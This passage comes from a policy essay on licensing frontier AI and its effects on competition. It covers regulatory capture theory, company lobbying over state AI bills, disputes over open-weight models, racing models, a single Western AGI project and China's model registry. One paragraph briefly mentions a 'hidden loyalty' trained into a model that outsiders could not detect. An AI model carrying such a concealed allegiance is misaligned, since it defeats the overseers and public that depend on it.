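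Appeals matter most when officials can stop a product without warning. An appeal to people outside the original team could correct a mistake, but it would have to be very quick. The controls on Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days, and an ordinary court case would barely have begun in that time. If restrictions lapsed after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended them, the burden of going to court would fall on the government. American courts already require something similar when the government licenses speech. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor must act promptly, go to court to stop a film from being shown, and prove its case there. Whether this protects AI developers depends on whether judges treat a model or its output as speech, which is unsettled.

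Existing law protects companies less than it seems to. Just Security argues that courts would immediately block a mandatory permit system without a basis in statute, and the executive order cites no statute. But a voluntary system doesn't need one, and the order gives companies no rights they can enforce. Export controls are authorized by a statute that exempts most decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. A company also has to be willing to sue the officials who will review its next model. A large company with a famous product can risk that more easily than a start-up, so judicial review on its own would mainly protect incumbents. Rules that apply automatically, such as a restriction that expires, protect companies that can't afford a lawsuit or can't risk angering officials.

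Only Congress can settle most of this. The Center for American Progress wants it to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, subject to compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. These limits would apply whatever legal authority the president used, so officials could not avoid them by using export controls instead. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

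A statute could also harm competition. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme may miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part or if the definition is too narrow. Congress might respond by making the review compulsory and extending it to more companies, some of them small. The 2026 system was secretive, but it applied to very few developers. Even with published criteria, firm deadlines and a right of appeal, a law could make the market more concentrated if it extended the review to developers behind the frontier who are not now subject to it. To avoid that, Congress would need to keep the threshold close to the frontier and specify in advance when an open-weight model would lose its exemption.

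## The regulatory-capture objection and replies to it

The companies that an AI law covers will try to influence its wording. Critics of licensing expect the largest developers to succeed. These critics think leading AI companies warn about danger partly because they want rules that would hurt their competitors more than themselves.

### Who should want which rule

The regulatory-capture objection is much older than AI. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and that it mostly works for their benefit. An influential industry can ask the state for subsidies, help keeping prices up, limits on substitute products or control over who enters the market. Stigler thought established firms would usually prefer control over entry to subsidies, because subsidies attract newcomers who take a share of them.

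Small groups have an advantage in this kind of politics. Suppose a licensing rule moves $1 billion a year from 100 million customers to five companies. Each company gains $200 million and will readily pay for lobbyists, while each customer loses only $10, so very few will write to Congress about it.

If AI developers behave as Stigler expected, the leaders will ask for licences that newcomers find hard to get. They will also want limits on open-weight models, the main substitute for their own.

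In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a firm can profit even from a rule that raises its own costs. The firm gains if the rule pushes up the market price by more than it adds to the firm's cost per unit. In the entry model used earlier for compliance costs, suppose a rule adds x to the leader's unit cost and y to the unit cost of each of its n − 1 competitors. The price rises by (x + (n − 1)y)/(n + 1), so the leader's margin grows if

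(n − 1)y > nx

With five firms, the leader gains when a rule raises its competitors' unit costs by more than 1.25 times as much as its own. If the rule raises everyone's unit costs equally, all five lose. A duty to monitor every conversation might easily meet this condition when the leader is a closed developer, because it already monitors its users, while an open-weight competitor can't monitor people who run its model on their own computers.

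Paperwork is a fixed cost, so in this model it raises prices only if a competitor leaves. Suppose five equal developers each earn $2 billion a year before fixed costs, just enough to cover them. If one left, the others would each earn $880 million, or 44 per cent, more. A rule that costs each firm $20 million has about a 3 per cent chance of driving one out. A leader certain to survive would therefore pay $20 million for an expected gain of $26 million, and the $6 million difference would hardly justify a political campaign.

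Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules win public support. Baptists had moral reasons for wanting American states to ban Sunday liquor sales, and bootleggers profited because legal shops were closed. Neither group had to talk to the other, and the Baptists were sincere. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the theory to AI and casts safety advocates as the Baptists.

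The table shows what these theories imply if companies simply follow their commercial interests.

| Rule | Likely supporters | Likely opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for all large training runs | Leaders that expect quick approval | Followers, open-weight developers, investors in start-ups |
| Safety reports from companies with over $500 million of revenue | Perhaps a leader that already publishes them | Other large developers |
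| Safety tests for every capable model, open or closed | Closed developers with strong safeguards | Open-weight developers, their users and chipmakers |
| A federal ban on state AI laws, with no federal rules in their place | Nearly all developers | Hardly any developer |

### From Altman's licence to Sacks's charge

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke those licences. He added that the rules should not slow down small companies, researchers or open-source developers.

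Two months later, a group from universities, think tanks and industry published a white paper on regulating "frontier" models, a term it introduced, according to an article in Lawfare. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that a general-purpose model is like a pen or a computer, because its maker can't guarantee that every use will be safe. He thought that demanding such a guarantee would in practice keep the full model from the public, and that the companies and governments that still had it could then do far more than people who could buy only a restricted product. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses and keep models open.

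Howard's argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Licences could concentrate power even if every company that asked for them was sincere.

In October 2025, President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

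A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a rebuttal, which Nolan (2025) covered in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Amodei pointed out that California's SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million of revenue, and that Anthropic had supported the exemption. He also said harming start-ups would make no sense, since they are among Anthropic's most important customers.

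The exemption answers the charge about SB 53 well, because a law can't raise the costs of companies it exempts. The point about customers is only a partial answer. Start-ups that build on Claude are Anthropic's customers, but others build on competitors' open-weight models, and Anthropic would gain if those models became harder to get.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

That conflict of interest became much more visible in July 2026, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close in capability to the best American models. Some American officials considered restricting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on companies that copied American models by distillation, according to Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026).

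On July 24, Nvidia and 24 other organisations published a letter against restrictions, arguing that competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. OpenAI and Google signed within days, after their absence had drawn news coverage. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* puts the total at 77 organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was then the only frontier developer to decline.

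Amodei answered on July 27 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He said that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do little for safety, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones using them for crime. He conceded that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competitors, but said this had never been his aim, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

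Anthropic does want to keep powerful chips away from authoritarian governments, stop industrial-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Each of these would burden Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic. Chip controls limit the Chinese developers that make the best open models. A crackdown on distillation takes away a cheap way to catch up. A compulsory safety test is much harder for an open model to pass, because any user can remove its safeguards. Anthropic would very probably gain from all three under Salop and Scheffman's condition, and this is better evidence for the objection than anything in SB 53.

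Masnick argues that Anthropic claims to oppose a ban on open-weights models but asks to prohibit what makes them useful. He also doubts that Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, which had not been available for long. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, said that a ban would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

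But the other side has financial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model, and Microsoft rents out computers to run it on. Sacks is a venture capitalist. In Yandle's terms, these companies and investors could be the bootleggers for light regulation, with open-source enthusiasts as their Baptists.

The argument continued in August, when Sacks compared Amodei's plans to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Amodei said it was a false choice to set people who fear that regulation leads to capture and concentrated power against people who want to distribute AI widely (Fortune, 2026).

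Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would put less weight on controlling models. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want to make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that keeping powerful AI in a few hands makes society more fragile, because many products then depend on the same few models.

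Resilience measures, such as repairing hospital software or watching for new diseases, have a clear advantage for competition because they protect people from every developer's models without requiring any developer to get a licence. The approach is weakest where attack is much easier than defence. In his July statement, Amodei gives the example of biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus while a defence takes years even in the best case. If he is right, resilience can't replace controls on the most dangerous models. He says tests before release should settle the question, though such tests would themselves be a regulation that favours Anthropic.

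### What companies did when laws came up

Nobody can observe motives directly, so a better test is to compare the companies' positions on real bills with the theories' predictions. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of very expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, a form of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. The table includes Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in many AI start-ups.

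| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Federal pre-emption in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked California to accept EU or federal commitments instead | Asked for it |
| Google | Opposed it | Industry groups it belongs to opposed it | Asked for it |
| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a positive step once it was law | Lobbied for the ban |
| Anthropic | Asked for weaker enforcement, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it | Opposed the ban, but wanted a federal standard |
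| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed it | Opposed it | Supported it |

OpenAI, Google and Meta mostly behaved as if they expected the rules to hurt their profits. SB 1047 covered only the richest developers, so it gave them little protection from smaller competitors. Altman proposed a licensing agency to one Senate committee in 2023, but in May 2025 he told another that having to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind, or he may have supported regulation only in principle. Either way, OpenAI did not use its influence to get a licensing law.

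Andreessen Horowitz's opposition is weaker evidence that the law would hurt start-ups. The firm invests in start-ups and would oppose a law that hurt them, but it would also oppose one that only lowered the value of its larger investments.

The debate over New York's RAISE Act reversed the usual accusation that large AI developers support regulation to burden smaller rivals. In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticised the bill as too broad and said its fines could be a real risk to smaller companies. Alex Bores, its sponsor, replied that the bill didn't apply to those companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the Act after New York's governor signed it in December.

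More of the money went to fighting state regulation than to supporting it. Leading the Future, a campaign group that wants light national rules and attacked Bores's run for Congress, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The *New York Times* reported the same month that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

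Ordinary lobbying budgets are less informative about AI lobbying. Federal disclosures for 2025 show about $26 million for Meta and about $3 million each for OpenAI and Anthropic, but Meta's total covers many subjects besides AI.

Anthropic is therefore the only one of these companies whose conduct fits the accusation reasonably well, but its conduct also fits a sincere belief that AI is dangerous. If cynical and sincere companies would both ask for safety tests, Anthropic's request for them doesn't reveal its motives. Actions that cost Anthropic money are better evidence, such as keeping Mythos off the open market in April 2026, though that also brought it publicity and a reputation for powerful models.

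Anthropic's warnings may also have cost it sales. It used about five words in every 1,000 on risk, regulation or restrictions in 2026, eight times OpenAI's rate, according to a *Financial Times* analysis in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). Critics accused the company of helping to trigger the June restrictions on its models. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) notes that the restrictions came one day after Amodei published a long essay on AI policy. This outcome is only weak evidence that the warnings were sincere, because a plan to burden competitors could also have backfired.

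### Capture that weakens rules

Regulatory capture can make rules too lenient as well as too strict, though the usual objection assumes the latter. *Regulatory Capture* (2026), a blog post, gives the example of the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers in 2010. The agency's staff had accepted meals, gifts and sometimes illegal payments from oil companies, and had approved inspection reports without real checks.

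*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. The definition excludes bad laws that companies had no part in and successful lobbying for good ones.

Researchers interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in January and February 2024. Most worried about weak rules or none at all. The form of industry influence they mentioned most often was agenda-setting (15 of 17 interviews), which means steering officials towards some problems and away from others, for example by presenting regulation as a gift to China. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private dinners, came up in 13 interviews and influence over academics in 10. Only three interviewees talked about companies using policy to hurt competitors. One doubted that barriers to entry mattered "when we're talking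 about billion-dollar training runs", and another thought AI companies had too little commercial success to be seeking such barriers yet.

These numbers reflect what a group of informed people noticed, and don't measure how often each method is used or whether it works. The researchers chose interviewees for their expertise and availability, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They also showed each interviewee a list of methods before asking which mattered most, which probably raised the counts. Even in a random sample of 17, a count of 15 would be compatible with a true share of about 64 to 99 per cent, and a count of 13 with 50 to 93 per cent. The two-interview gap between agenda-setting and advocacy is therefore too small to rank one above the other.

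The interviews are also old. The argument that AI companies lack commercial success no longer holds, since Anthropic had revenue of $16 billion in the first half of 2026. The point about billion-dollar training runs still holds at the frontier, but it never applied to start-ups that adapt an open model. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against declaring capture while the debate continues. They also question the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture that seem to serve the accuser's interests.

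There are plausible examples of companies weakening rules. According to the forum post *Reverse regulatory capture*, OpenAI lobbied the EU not to class its GPT models as "high risk", a label that would have brought strict duties. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded the start-up Mistral and lobbied for an exemption that would have helped it. So small companies can seek special treatment too, and an exemption meant to protect competition may result from lobbying.

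Companies can sometimes resist a rule without openly opposing it. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that they can offer safety tools and voluntary standards that draw officials' attention away from legal requirements. The tools may have this effect even if they work well. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that demands for more evidence can also stall regulation, because the reporting duties that would supply the evidence are themselves regulation.

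Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, analyze how safety rules affect the developer of a general AI model and a second company that adapts it for customers. If the law sets a badly designed minimum for safety spending, the developer may spend less on safety and rely on the other company's legal duties, which lowers overall safety. In their analysis, better rules make the product safer and leave both companies better off.

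That second result shows that a company can gain from a rule that is good for everyone else. A company's interest is a reason to check its evidence and preferred wording more carefully, but it doesn't show that the rule is wrong, just as Nvidia's chip sales don't show that open-weight models are dangerous. A harder question for any proposal is whether a less restrictive rule would reduce the danger as much. For example, if Anthropic asked for every model to have classifiers that only a closed developer can operate, a regulator could instead ask for evidence that the model is safe and let each developer choose how to provide it.

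### Safeguards, and who pays the regulator

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* that rules meant to make AI safe are at serious risk of capture, and reviews possible remedies. AI has most of the features that make capture likely under Stigler's theory. A few companies have billions of dollars at stake, the public has little idea what a licence condition means, and regulators depend on the industry for information and staff. A safety regulator is also hard to judge by results, because a long period without a catastrophe might mean that the regulator did its job or that the danger was small.

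Funding is one remedy, but its source matters. ControlAI suggests that fees from the regulated companies could pay for its proposed agency, as they do at the FDA, "to ensure prompt regulatory action". A steady income would let the agency hire enough reviewers to avoid long queues, which hurt small companies most, and taxpayers wouldn't have to pay for the industry's supervision.

An agency funded by the developers it licenses has a conflict of interest. Suppose the agency costs $100 million a year and five frontier developers share the bill equally. Each pays $20 million, or 20 per cent of the budget, which is above the share at which a client threatens an auditor's independence. If the agency revokes one developer's licence, it must either lose a fifth of its income or raise the other developers' fees to $25 million each, which gives them a reason to complain about the decision.

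The agency could depend less on each developer for funding by charging the many companies that would need the compute and application licences ControlAI proposes. A three-person start-up would then help pay for supervising OpenAI. Fees proportional to revenue would be fairer to small companies, but they would make the agency depend even more on the largest company.

A better arrangement would separate the agency's budget from its decisions. Congress would set the budget, and companies would pay fees to the Treasury in proportion to their revenue. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which ControlAI cites as a model for its panel of commissioners, works roughly this way. It collects fees, but Congress decides what it can spend. Lobbyists could still ask Congress to cut the agency's budget, and Wei and colleagues list an agency without enough money to enforce its rules as one possible result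 of capture.

ControlAI's other safeguards protect the agency more from politicians than from companies. The commissioners would serve staggered terms, and neither party could hold much more than half the seats. A separate board with the power to order shutdowns would hear from industry, and a scientific group would draw on universities such as MIT and Stanford. Many academics depend on AI companies for grants or computing power, so the group's members should at least disclose who funds them. Public funding for AI research would do more than disclosure to protect their independence.

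Wei and colleagues match other remedies to particular kinds of influence. Disclosure rules would expose lobbying, while conflict-of-interest reviews and better pay would make it less tempting for officials to move to the companies they regulate. Better pay would be harder to provide, because no government is likely to match a leading AI company's salaries. Outside groups also need access while officials are still drafting a rule, because most of the choices may already be made by the time of a public hearing. They did not have that access in August 2026, when officials privately discussed a review framework with a few companies.

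Competition between regulators is a more radical idea. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and companies choose among them. Ball (2025) proposes a similar but optional scheme. Private bodies that the government authorises and oversees would certify developers, who would in return get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

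Several certifiers would be harder to capture than a single agency if each had to defend its reputation. But a developer may choose the most lenient one, so the government has to be willing to close certifiers that approve dangerous models. The reward for certification in Ball's plan is also worth more to a rich company. In the earlier liability example, the large company expected to pay 20 times as much for very large accidents as the small one, so the small company would have much less reason to get certified, even though its victims would be less likely to receive full compensation.

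JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, recommends sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless lawmakers renew it, and sunrise clauses, which can delay a rule until set conditions are met. A sunset clause would suit compute thresholds, which cover more small companies as chips get cheaper. But companies with permanent lobbyists would be best prepared for each renewal, and could end a useful rule just by preventing a vote. Congress could limit that risk by letting only the threshold expire and automatically replacing it with a stricter or looser one set by a published formula.

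## National champions and single state-backed projects

A government that buys from the developers it licenses can come to favour a few of them, even if no company lobbies for this. Suppose an intelligence agency uses one developer's model to search intercepted messages. To make the model useful, the agency has to show the developer's staff secret material. Those staff need security clearances and guarded offices, which rivals lack, so it is easiest to give the same company the next contract. The contracts help pay for a better model, and after a few years the agency's own software depends on that model.

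Officials can hardly suspend a company's licence once the government relies on its model. If a suspension would cost ordinary customers $1 billion and the government's own operations $3 billion, it makes sense only when the expected harm from the model reaches $4 billion. The threshold for an equally popular rival with no government customers is $1 billion, so the favoured company can take four times as much risk before officials have a reason to stop it.

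Carpenter and Ezell point out that a small number of firms is also easier to supervise. A government's dependence on a company doesn't always protect that company. The Pentagon was a customer of Anthropic's when it declared the company a supply chain risk.

### Champions, mergers and state laboratories

State sponsorship takes several forms, and they affect competition differently.

| | Favoured private firm | Merged national project | State-owned developer |
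|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Private investors, sometimes with state funds | The state, or companies under its direction | The state |
| Domestic rivals at the frontier | Remain, at a disadvantage | None | May remain |
| Example | Huawei in 5G | Only proposals so far | China Telecom, which has its own models |

Merging five equal developers into a single state-backed project would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for frontier development from 2,000 to 10,000. If the project then let five companies adapt and sell its model, the index for AI services could stay at 2,000, but all five would be selling versions of one model and one body could cut them all off. A state-owned developer can instead reduce concentration. If it joined five equal firms and took an equal share, the index would fall to 1,667, but the state would have a conflict of interest because it would be licensing its own competitors.

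China's success with its national champions Huawei and ZTE in 5G informed its approach to AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes a technology sector that thrives on state-backed investment.

DeepSeek is the closest to a national champion among China's AI developers. The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) calls it the "national AI champion". The June deal required investors to put their money into a partnership managed by DeepSeek's chief executive, which probably limits their influence. Some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a later round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial,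 Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* lists the state telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors in DeepSeek's Series B round.

DeepSeek was already famous by early 2025, so the state's investment looks more like backing a successful company than choosing which company would succeed. But DeepSeek's rivals now need approval from a government whose companies own part of DeepSeek.

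### The racing argument for fewer developers

Some people would welcome fewer developers on safety grounds. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give the argument a mathematical form. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
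- The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 1, a team that drops every precaution gains an advantage equal to the whole gap between the least and most capable teams possible. If µ is 5, the advantage is a fifth of that gap.

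In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and it has now made that win riskier, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

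s = µ/(en), or complete safety if this comes to 1 or more

When µ and e are both 1, two competing teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, while five teams each choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Each extra rival lowers a careful team's chance of winning, so the team has less to lose by taking risks.

The table uses the paper's formulas for all three cases it considers, with e at 0.5.

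| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 5 | Five teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

A race with more teams is usually more dangerous, but not when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a five-team race is unlikely to be weak. Teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, even their own, so a regulator that published every developer's test results might make a race more dangerous.

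In the model, a licensing law that reduced five developers to four with µ at 1 would lower the chance of disaster by 4 to 10 percentage points. That would be a large benefit if the model described the real market, but several of its assumptions are doubtful. It assumes a single race with a single winner, whereas today's developers release one model after another, and a company a few months behind can still sell its product. It also assumes that customers never reward safety. Finally, it assumes that every team knows its own risk exactly, which leaves out the danger of a merged project honestly underestimating its risk.

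The model also does not include a regulator. If a licensing agency could hold every team to a safety level of at least 0.95, the chance of disaster would be at most 5 per cent, whether there were two teams or twenty. The case for fewer developers is therefore strongest where licensing fails to control what developers do. A supporter of concentration could plausibly argue that licensing will fail more often with twenty developers to inspect, but that argument is based on the difficulty of inspection rather than on racing.

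### One Western project

Merging all the American developers wouldn't end the race, because China would still be in it. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note from the research group Forethought, considers how a merger would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

A single state-backed project would largely end competition between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. The benefit of ending that competition depends on how harmful it would otherwise have been. Regulation could slow a race between separate companies, and rivals also have reasons to expose each other's mistakes and publish safety research.

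A merged project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling all Western chips would speed up the project, and a bigger lead would give the United States more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But the project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive than separate developers. China might respond by merging its own developers or blockading Taiwan, where many of the chips come from. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause, however large the lead.

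The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would be a more attractive target. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, it would also have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves from stealing models than to stop China, which has the skill to mount a serious attack and would have more reason to try.

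A single project would most clearly affect power, by making it easier for a small group to seize control of the country. Nobody outside the project would have the same expertise, so outsiders would find it harder to detect a hidden loyalty trained into the model. The project also wouldn't have to sell its best system to keep up with competitors. And it would work more closely with the government, partly because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

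Forethought concludes that centralising is probably harmful because it concentrates power, but that anyone very confident either way is mistaken. This conclusion depends partly on the likelihood of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, which its researchers put below 10 per cent, lower than many others do. Someone who put it at 50 per cent, and thought a merger would greatly reduce it, could reasonably accept much more concentration.

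A merger could come with safeguards, such as limits on lobbying or a duty to let many companies adapt the model. Forethought is sceptical of these because a powerful project could ignore them. Competition, by contrast, restrains a company even if it ignores the rules.

 

Forethought disputes the claim that rising training costs make a merger inevitable, arguing that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Governments can also get what they need through defence contracts. Another option is to keep several projects but require each to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. This is a form of licensing, which could therefore be an alternative to a single project as well as a step towards one.

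### China's approval system

China already requires companies to complete a government process before offering generative AI services to the public. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, describes how this worked in 2024, based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers. A company first registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality. For a public product, it then files the model, with a safety self-assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials accounts to test the model, and if they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again.

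Scholars disagreed about whether this was only registration or a licence in practice. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) treats it as approval before sale. A company that skips it can face a blocked launch, a fine or, in extreme cases, criminal charges.

The number of approved services grew from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025). It reached 748 at the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026) and 1,245 by October 31, 2026 (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). By then, another 955 applications that run on an approved model had registered with local offices, a lighter process that resembles ControlAI's application licence.

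These figures make an earlier criticism outdated. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) compared China's 70 registered language models in March 2024 with more than 500,000 open models on the website Hugging Face, and concluded that strict central regulation can slow innovation. The comparison was also unfair, because most models on Hugging Face are not public services.

Small companies make up most of the register. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations in November 2025, and 76 per cent of the organisations had only one. The five organisations with the most entries, led by Tencent and ByteDance, had 105 in total, less than 2 per cent of all entries. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian found that private companies dominated and state-owned ones played a secondary role.

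But the number of entries in the register does not measure how customers are divided among developers. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone had more than 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). Established developers may also benefit because the register lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. If updates do escape a full review, an established developer can release a new version while a newcomer waits two to five months for its first approval.

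Subsidies can help small companies meet filing requirements. Qian reports that dozens of cities pay between 500,000 and 5 million yuan ($71,500 to $715,000) for each successful filing, which could more than cover a small company's paperwork costs. The subsidies also encourage companies to file models that few people want. Five provinces account for over 80 per cent of filed models, partly because richer local governments can pay more.

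China therefore shows that requiring approval before release need not limit a market to a few sellers, at least when applicants can keep trying and cities pay them to apply. It is weaker evidence about frontier licences, because officials mainly test a model's answers about politics, which are much easier to fix than an ability to help with weapons. Chinese developers have also faced less foreign competition, since officials had told Tencent and Ant Group by early 2023 not to offer ChatGPT. A single state also decides what all the sellers may offer, however many there are.

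### Independence in a one-party state

ControlAI wants countries to adopt its licensing system by treaty, each with a regulator that is independent of political decisions and can shut down training runs or dissolve companies. It is hard to see how such a regulator could stay independent in China, where the Communist Party leads the system and the central government can overrule regulators when its priorities change. The state could sign the treaty, create the agency and then press it to overlook a favoured developer's training run.

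Local officials could also weaken enforcement. Between 2013 and 2017, governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling air quality monitors, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A city that regards an AI company as its regional champion might similarly delay an inspection. Such protection could keep more companies in business but reduce safety.

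Requiring regulators to be independent may be a mistake. A treaty could instead rely on competent national staff and outside checks. China's nuclear regulators, for example, are not independent of the Party, but they work with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Political pressure is also a problem in the United States, as the American export order against Anthropic's models showed.

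### Countries without frontier developers

If the United States and China license frontier AI, most other countries will be subject to decisions they had no part in. Most of the world's AI compute is in those two countries, and *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's 2025 share at less than 5 per cent. The paper warns that a country relying on foreign providers could lose access in a crisis or pay more when chips are scarce. Such a country could also lose tax revenue if AI replaces its workers and the profits go abroad.

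Countries that import AI systems also get the exporter's rules. China increasingly builds political requirements into its AI systems, according to Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026). A country can remove some of these requirements from an open-weight model by modifying it, but not from a closed one. A government that hosts a data centre can tax and inspect it, but the models running there still need updates from their foreign owner.

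A country that is refused an export license by one of two rival states can turn to the other. If the two governments agreed that every export needed approval from both, either could block it, as with Plan A's chips. Such an agreement could make AI safer but leave other countries more dependent on the two powers.

An international licensing body's effect on start-ups would depend on whether its licence replaced national ones or was required as well. If it replaced 30 national licences, a start-up would make one application instead of 30, but a single refusal would shut it out of all 30 countries. If it were required as well, one more regulator could refuse the start-up. Countries could instead accept each other's licences, so that a developer needed only one, but developers would then apply to the most lenient regulator.

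How an international body allocates votes matters as much as what powers it has. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would formalise American and Chinese control by giving each country a veto. A body in which countries without developers had real votes would disperse control, but the two leading states have little reason to join one. Governments signed an agreement founding a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), but giving it power over American and Chinese developers would be much harder.

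An international body could also inspect developers and report its findings while leaving licensing to national governments. Smaller countries would then have better evidence about the models they import, and developers wouldn't need another approval. The United States and China would still decide which models to release.

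## Duties on licence holders to share access and knowledge

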